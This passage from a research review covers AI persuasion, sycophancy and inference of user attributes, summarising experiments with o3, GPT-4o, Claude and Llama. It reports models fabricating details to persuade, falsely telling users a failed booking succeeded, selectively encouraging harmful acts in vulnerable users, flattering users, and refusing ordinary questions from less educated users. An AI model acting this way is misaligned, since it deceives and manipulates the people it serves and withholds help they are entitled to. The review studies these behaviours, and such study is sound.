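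The results with human targets are less certain. The first experiment had about 200 games in each condition, but the second kept only 184 of 413 games and the third only 146 of 422. In most of the excluded games, the target's first choice, before any conversation, was not the one that best fitted their values. The 94% figure comes from just 18 games.

When the researchers put those games back in, o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders in the third experiment when it could see the target's information. However, its lead when the information was hidden also became significant, and the difference between its own results with and without the information was no longer significant. Whether o3 matched or beat people at changing real opinions without that information therefore depends on which games are included.

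### How o3 won without asking

To find out what had changed when people replaced the bot, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden role-playing games, o3's messages persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. o3 had not become better at working out which facts to reveal, and it asked fewer questions than before, at 0.4 per game.

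People were easier to persuade than the bot for several reasons. Some volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals seemed equally good, people could switch to the persuader's, while the bot always kept its earlier choice. In the third experiment, o3 could also change how much people cared about something. The role-players almost never chose a proposal that was worse for their assigned values than the bot's choice would have been, so mistakes alone don't explain the difference.

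o3 also made things up. In a game about ocean energy, it told a target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and that installation would avoid the spawning season. The game specified only whether each proposal would help or harm the sea, energy production and the local economy. The target chose o3's proposal. A few printed conversations can't show how much such inventions contributed to o3's success, but the bot would have ignored them.

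A model can persuade people without planning theory of mind, so its persuasiveness is poor evidence that it understands them. Its lack of understanding also does little to protect people from being persuaded.

When o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, its success rate against the bot rose from 6% to 65%, so it was much better at using this information than at obtaining it. A profile built from survey answers or past conversations would spare a model from having to obtain the information itself. The evidence is weaker for human targets, because the increase from 51% to 66% in the role-playing games was not significant and the increase from 43% to 94% depended on the exclusion rules.

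Moore and colleagues suggest that o3's understanding of people is associative, not causal. But they say its failure against the bot could also be due to weak planning, poor tracking of information, or how unusual the bot was as a partner. Language models learn mostly from conversations in which people volunteer relevant information, and the bot never did.

Some failures may come from the game's software, which used GPT-4o to recognise when a persuader had revealed a fact or asked a question. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 that revealed a fact. Human persuaders' messages went through the same software, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions before they argue.

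### What a profile adds in larger trials

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received a profile with the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards their opponent's side.

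When GPT-4 had a profile of the person it was debating, the odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no profile. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% of the cases where they differed. Without a profile, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was small enough to be due to chance. Profiles did not detectably help human opponents.

The paper originally reported that the profile itself made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated benefit is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the 95% interval runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so the trial was too small to show whether the profile helped.

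The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect a small benefit. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The table compares several ways of making the models more persuasive, with effects in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| Change | Extra persuasion | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information, or training it to use such information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
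| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive, with open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies the same way, with models already trained by their developers for conversation | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |

Personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive, far less than one might expect from the MindGames results. One reason may be that a MindGames profile contains exactly what determines the target's choice. One target may favor a proposal because it speeds up development while another opposes it for the same reason, and the persuader can tell from the profile which target it has. Someone's age and party are much less reliable guides to what would change their mind about housing policy. Another reason may be that a good argument in a political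 discussion helps persuade most listeners, so the model has less need to choose between arguments.

As well as demographic facts, some models in these experiments saw how strongly the participant agreed with the position at the start and a written explanation of why. No form of personalisation added more than one point. Either the models made poor use of people's reasons, or those reasons mattered less than the general quality of the argument.

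The experiments measured only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. Even without a profile, all the models could respond to what people wrote. With GPT-4.5, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a fixed message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, and some from having time to make more arguments.

The method of choosing replies also involves predicting the listener's reaction, much as CToM checks its drafts against a predicted reaction. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's view, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With this method, the small Llama-3.1-8B became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model may have learned what works on a particular person at a particular point,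 or what works on nearly everyone. The small effect of profiles therefore doesn't show that predicting people's reactions is unimportant.

A message tailored to an inaccurate profile can be less persuasive than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations. Messages tailored to the recipient's demographic group raised more money than general ones in one of two studies. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong group did worse than general ones, perhaps because recipients felt the appeal was meant for someone else. Models that infer profiles will sometimes get them wrong, which would reduce the already small benefit of tailoring.

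### Facts and accuracy

In the British experiments, models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moore and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since o3 revealed more facts than human persuaders in all three of their experiments.

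The claims also became less accurate as models became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when a prompt told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of that combination's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

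The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, developers could make a persuasive model more truthful without making it much less persuasive, but people would still be at risk from uncorrected models.

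Telling newer models to use facts doesn't always make them more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people. In the first experiment, the same prompt reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made only small differences to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Whether facts persuade may therefore depend on how a model selects and presents them.

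Chen and colleagues also compared the models with real campaign advertising. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the chatbots had more time to persuade people, because the video lasted less than a minute and a conversation typically had seven turns. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

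These conversations gave the chatbots little evidence about the people they were persuading. The median participant typed 68 words, while the chatbot wrote more than 600. A chatbot can infer something from 68 words, but the imbalance suggests that the effect came mostly from its arguments.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

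In the best-known experiment, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence.

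A person's reasons for a belief are useful here because they determine which facts are relevant. Someone may believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A general defence of the official account may not address that point, but a model given the reason can explain that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. The model doesn't have to infer the reason, because the participant has written it down. It is less clear how much the tailoring adds, since a good general explanation might also address the most common reasons.

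An operator could use the same procedure to argue for a false belief. For example, a model could ask why someone trusts a vaccine and then look for the claims most likely to weaken that trust. The person benefits only if the operator wants to correct the person's beliefs and the model's claims are accurate.

### Deceiving people with true statements

Checking facts would not catch every misuse of a user model. In the MindGames example, the target hears only true statements but chooses A, which is worth one point to it, over B, which is worth two. The persuader used its knowledge of the target to decide what to leave out. A salesperson who knows that a customer cares about running costs could do the same by describing a car's price and comfort but not its fuel consumption.

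An AI agent can also mislead people without a conversation, by controlling what they see. Slater and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to shift the blame for something it did onto another agent. It could make the records that implicate the other agent easy to find and suppress the rest. The same ability has honest uses, as when an assistant shows a user the latest flight data so that they realise a friend's plane will be late.

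In a planning version of the Sally-Anne test, when the character's belief had to be false, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, people 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. People and all the models did better when the belief was true.

Slater and colleagues consider that difference encouraging because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks of this kind than at deceptive ones. But models probably do worse at creating a false belief because they have to keep the character from seeing something, which makes the plan harder. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, so it may shrink further as models improve. The test doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, since the researchers set the goals and gave no reasons for them.

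### Persuasion during ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject with a model that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a ChatGPT-like assistant on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their previous assistant.

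For the next eight weeks, some participants used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. Other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

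Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 SD, which was only just statistically significant, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion would have changed it by an estimated one point, and the true effect could have been zero.

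The main obstacle was that the assistant had too few opportunities to bring up UBI. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of those people still never had a conversation that mentioned UBI. If the covert messages had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on the others was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 SD, which is still small.

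Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a company that wanted to change many people's views would have to persuade them openly, which is easier to notice and regulate. This is convincing for subjects that users rarely mention, but less reassuring when users raise the subject themselves, for instance by asking a chatbot which candidate to vote for. The chatbot then has a chance to persuade that the covert assistant usually lacked, and the user may volunteer what they care about.

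## Chatbots that please and comfort their users

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with what people already think. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was too sycophantic.

### The withdrawn update

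OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, admitted that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

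The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. Another concerned memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

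Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some of the company's expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. But none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, since it judged the model partly by the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI wrote in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

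### How rewarding approval leads to sycophancy

Changes that look harmless can add up. In an invented example, Mia shows a chatbot an angry message she wants to send to her flatmate. The chatbot can explain how the flatmate may see the quarrel, or tell Mia that she is right.

| Reply | Main reward | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the flatmate's side | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tell Mia she is right | 0.6 | 0.9 |

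If ratings have weight w in training and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

explain = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

agree = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Agreeing earns more than the better reply once w is above one third. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes would each raise it by 0.1. With either change alone, the better reply still earns more, but both together raise w to 0.4, and the chatbot learns to agree.

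The chatbot can do this without a picture of Mia, just as the system that maximised ratings in the fractions example would have praised the pupil without a diagnosis. A picture of the user matters when people differ in what they reward. Suppose 2% of users rate a chatbot higher for agreeing with them, and the rest rate it lower by the same amount. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gets its best ratings by being candid. One that can recognise the 2% gets higher ratings by agreeing with them and being candid with everyone else.

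### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had it talk to simulated users, trained it to give more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down, and repeated the process with the updated model.

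In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned one, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

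The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and their descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when no user was described as gullible, so it could pick up other cues.

Such targeting is hard to detect with average scores. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether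 they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had built in the weakness that the chatbot exploited. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as some small group of real people would reward harmful replies. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the raters whom developers pay, so it can only learn what pleases them on average. A user's rating, however, comes with a conversation that may reveal who the user is.

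The GPT-4o update, about five months later, provides evidence from real users. OpenAI thinks their ratings probably contributed to the model's sycophancy. The company did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, and agreeing more with everyone would be enough to explain the behavior it described.

### Advice about quarrels

By 2025, many models besides GPT-4o were siding with users too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

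According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to answer the forum posts with a bare verdict, so the 51% does not describe the advice they would give in a conversation. The 47% is based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved, typically about 1,400 of more than 6,500. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be in percentage points, because a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero can't be calculated. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025. GPT-5 was the newest, and the others included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now.

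The researchers then ran three experiments to see how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows the difference between the effects of agreeing and disagreeing replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

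| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying who had supposedly written the reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. A warm, chatty tone made no detectable difference to how people judged the dispute. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but it also made no detectable difference to their judgement.

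People nevertheless rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and, in the live conversations, were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. So a developer who trains a model on ratings or counts return visits has a reason to keep it agreeing with users, even though this makes them less willing to apologise.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody knew who had been right in the real disputes, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do only just after the conversation, and did not check whether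 anyone made up.

The agreeing version of GPT-4o followed the same instruction for everyone, so it did not need to work out what each person wanted to hear. But its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or to consider that person's point of view, which takes a different kind of theory of mind. A chatbot could have a very accurate picture of Mia and still give her bad advice if it never considered what her flatmate thinks.

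### Warmth and wrong answers

Developers often want chatbots to sound friendly and caring, but training them to do so can make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chatbots and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep its content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on the new replies. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the training set contained only 3,667 pairs of messages.

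The warm models made more mistakes on questions with a known answer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for the public, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

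What users revealed about themselves also mattered, as the table shows.

| What the message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

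In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Warmth explains the errors better than the extra training itself or a loss of knowledge. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They had mostly kept their knowledge but did not always give the correct answer when it was unwelcome. Prompting models to be warm, without extra training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

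These results are compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a friendly tone did not make people more self-righteous, because their experiment changed the tone but kept the verdict the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to change their tone, the content changed too. They suspect this happens because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits from human text.

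Warm models made more mistakes even when they had no information about the user, so this harm doesn't depend on modelling the user either. Cues about the user can make it worse, though. A user's sadness is a reason to correct them gently, but the warm models more often failed to correct them at all.

### Feeling heard

The same warmth is part of what people value in chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, people bond with chatbots mainly because they feel understood and validated. Ta and colleagues studied 1,854 public reviews of the companion chatbot Replika and answers from 66 of its users, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Users described companionship and a place to talk without fear of judgement. People who write reviews or keep using a companion chatbot are more likely than others to have liked it,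 so the study can't show how often chatbots help.

Experimental results are more mixed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite earlier studies in which even short-term use made people less lonely. In their own trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, they asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

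By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or the change of season could have caused either result. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to use the chatbot more.

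The random assignment provides better evidence about design. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less dependent on it than those using text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, which critics of artificial empathy might not expect. However, they also used it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and adjusting for time leaves out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping people talking. Being assigned to talk about personal matters made people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than being free to choose the topic.

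### Attachment and addiction

"Attachment" and "addiction" may also not be the right words for heavy use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies. The reviewers found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies did not show that these bonds amount to attachment in the psychological sense or to a distinct addiction. People's involvement also varied widely.

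Other research suggests that strong involvement with chatbots is uncommon. In a survey described in PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, average closeness scores were fairly low. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of these students also got help from friends, family or professionals, but about two thirds still wanted more support. This suggests that chatbots mostly supplemented help that was insufficient.

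Some users do describe serious problems. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes people who tried to stop using chatbots and failed, or became distressed when they couldn't use one. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. These accounts can't establish how common such reactions are or whether they meet a clinical definition. But low averages can hide them, just as average test scores hid the harm to 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

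### Children who ask ChatGPT about other people

Children can also use chatbots to make sense of other people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University, published in September 2026. For each of 21 questions, they let 70 children aged six or eight choose whether to ask a parent in another room, over a phone, or ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet. The table gives the average number of times children chose ChatGPT, out of seven questions of each kind, calculated from the study's scores.

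| Kind of question | Example | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away is the moon? | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing? | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | What was my first word? | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The preference for ChatGPT on factual questions fits other research. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) reports that by the age of seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend. The finding on questions about other people is more surprising, because the answer often depends on things a parent may know. For example, a classmate who stares may be shy, curious or still upset about a fight the day before.

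ChatGPT could not easily tell these apart because, although it knew the child's name and interests, the researchers had told it not to ask follow-up questions. The children seem to have understood part of the difference, since they mostly chose their parents for questions about themselves. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Most also knew that ChatGPT can be wrong, including 94% of the eight-year-olds.

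The experiment measured only which source children chose, without assessing the answers or what the children learned from them. The children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which may have made it more attractive, and they all came from one Swedish university city. Astor and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could influence the words and ideas children use to understand other people. If a chatbot tends to take its user's side, a child who asks it about a quarrel at school may learn less about how the other child felt, just as Mia would about her flatmate.

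According to *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, assistants such as ChatGPT now share features with companion apps, including memory and a humanlike manner, and teenagers may use either kind socially.

### Whether a better picture of the user would help

Taking away a chatbot's picture of its users would mainly stop it from picking out people like the 2% who reward bad advice. As in the fractions example, the chatbot could still flatter users without that picture.

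A better picture of the user could reduce some harms if the chatbot used it well. The chatbot could infer that Mia wants to stay friends with her flatmate, and point out that the message would make this harder. It could also recognise when someone needs comfort before advice. Researchers could test this by giving models a true description of a user's long-term aims and checking whether the models then side less often with users who are in the wrong. They would also need to check that the models don't start criticising users who are in the right.

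The chatbot would still need a reason to act on those aims. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers look beyond immediate satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than a thumbs-up because it can reflect people's later regret about advice. But people don't always find out that advice was bad. If the flatmate moves out, Mia may conclude that the chatbot was right about her. How often people come back would be a worse measure, since people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

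Measuring what happens to people would be more informative but harder, and a chatbot could still pursue the wrong outcome. If it were rewarded when users were still on good terms with someone a month later, it might press them to apologise to a person who had mistreated them. Training over longer periods could also teach a model to manipulate people more effectively. Williams and colleagues expect this as methods improve, though their attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to show it.

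Developers can test for sycophancy directly without deciding what is best for each user. OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process and would hold back a model for sycophancy even if users liked it. A test that averages results across all users could still miss a chatbot that misleads only a few of them. To catch this, testers can repeat a request, changing only the description of the user, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the advice.

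## Inferring who the user is and acting on it

Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot a description of each user. Ordinary chatbots often don't have one, but users' messages provide much of the same information. Spelling, vocabulary and everyday details can suggest someone's age, education or income, and language models learn many of these associations from their training text.

### What ordinary text reveals

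*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, because drivers make hook turns mainly there. The researchers had nine models read comments by 520 Reddit users and infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers.

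These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which the Reddit users never confirmed. A model and a careful human investigator could both be wrong about the same person. But the models had less information than the researchers, who could see which forums the comments came from and search the web in difficult cases.

Deleting names and places gives little protection. After anonymisation software had processed the comments, the models still inferred many attributes from regional slang and context. Several clues together also reveal more than each one alone. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyses a post that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The first detail points to Doha and the second to an age of about 28 to 33, though the writer would probably consider neither private.

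A model can even infer some attributes of people who have written nothing. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini guessed people's age brackets from the advertisements they had seen. It was right 41% of the time, about twice as often as a simple baseline, but income was hard to infer.

### Reading a model's picture of its user

The researchers in these experiments asked the models to make inferences, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for inferences that a model makes without being asked. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a small open model, using 13,900 conversations in which a language model played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

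As the model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers, here 5,120 per word or word fragment. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(user has the attribute) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is the list of weights learned from labelled conversations, and σ is the function used earlier to turn any number into a probability. In an invented example with two numbers, a probe for "low status" has weights (0.6, 0.8) and the model's internal state is (−1, −0.5). Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives −1, which σ converts to a 27% probability that the user has low status.

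To read the model's representation of a user, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applied the probe at the end of that sentence. On conversations they had not used for training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in the conversations. They scored 98%, 92%, 97% and 96%, almost the same as the probes. The invented users' wording revealed who they were supposed to be, so a probe could score well even if the model had inferred nothing about them.

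### Changing the picture

A better test is to change the internal signal and see whether the answers change. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's internal state:

new x = x + Nθ

In the two-number example, N = 3 moves the state from (−1, −0.5) to (0.8, 1.9). The total becomes 2, and the probability of low status rises from 27% to 88%. The researchers made such changes in ten layers while the model wrote its answer. Probes trained at the end of the user's last message, just before the model replies, gave the best results.

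For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then gave GPT-4 two answers written under opposite settings and asked it to match each answer to its setting. It matched them correctly for 93 to 100% of questions, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the changes were harmful. The chatbot originally suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low. A participant in a later part of the study asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he changed his status to low.

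Garg's result doesn't affect this evidence, because a classifier that only reads the text can't change the model's answers. But pushing a model towards "low status" might make it write about cheap travel without changing any estimate of the user.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this more directly with three newer small models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation. Many of the conversations were real. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and passed these to a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the copy gave answers similar to the original model's.

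Editing the 128 numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. This is good evidence that the model holds a usable estimate of the user, though that estimate may be wrong. However, the edits were imprecise, and untargeted attributes also changed 37% of the time.

### Worse answers for some users

If a model's picture of a user affects its answers, some people may get worse ones. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly. Within each country, the biographies differed only in education.

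| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude fell to 69.3% when the user both had little education and came from Iran. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so low education can't explain its results. GPT-4 was barely affected here but lost two to three points with another set of less educated users.

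Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. With no biography, it correctly answered "nuclear" when asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat. It told "Alexei", from a Russian village, that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing.

The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and Claude may have mistaken them for roles to play. It answered one question about investment with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It seems to have been answering as Alexei instead of answering him, so some of its wrong answers may have been imitations of an uneducated man. Such imitation would still be a serious failure, but it is less likely with a real user whose messages don't begin with a life story.

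*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing influenced models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. For example, models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

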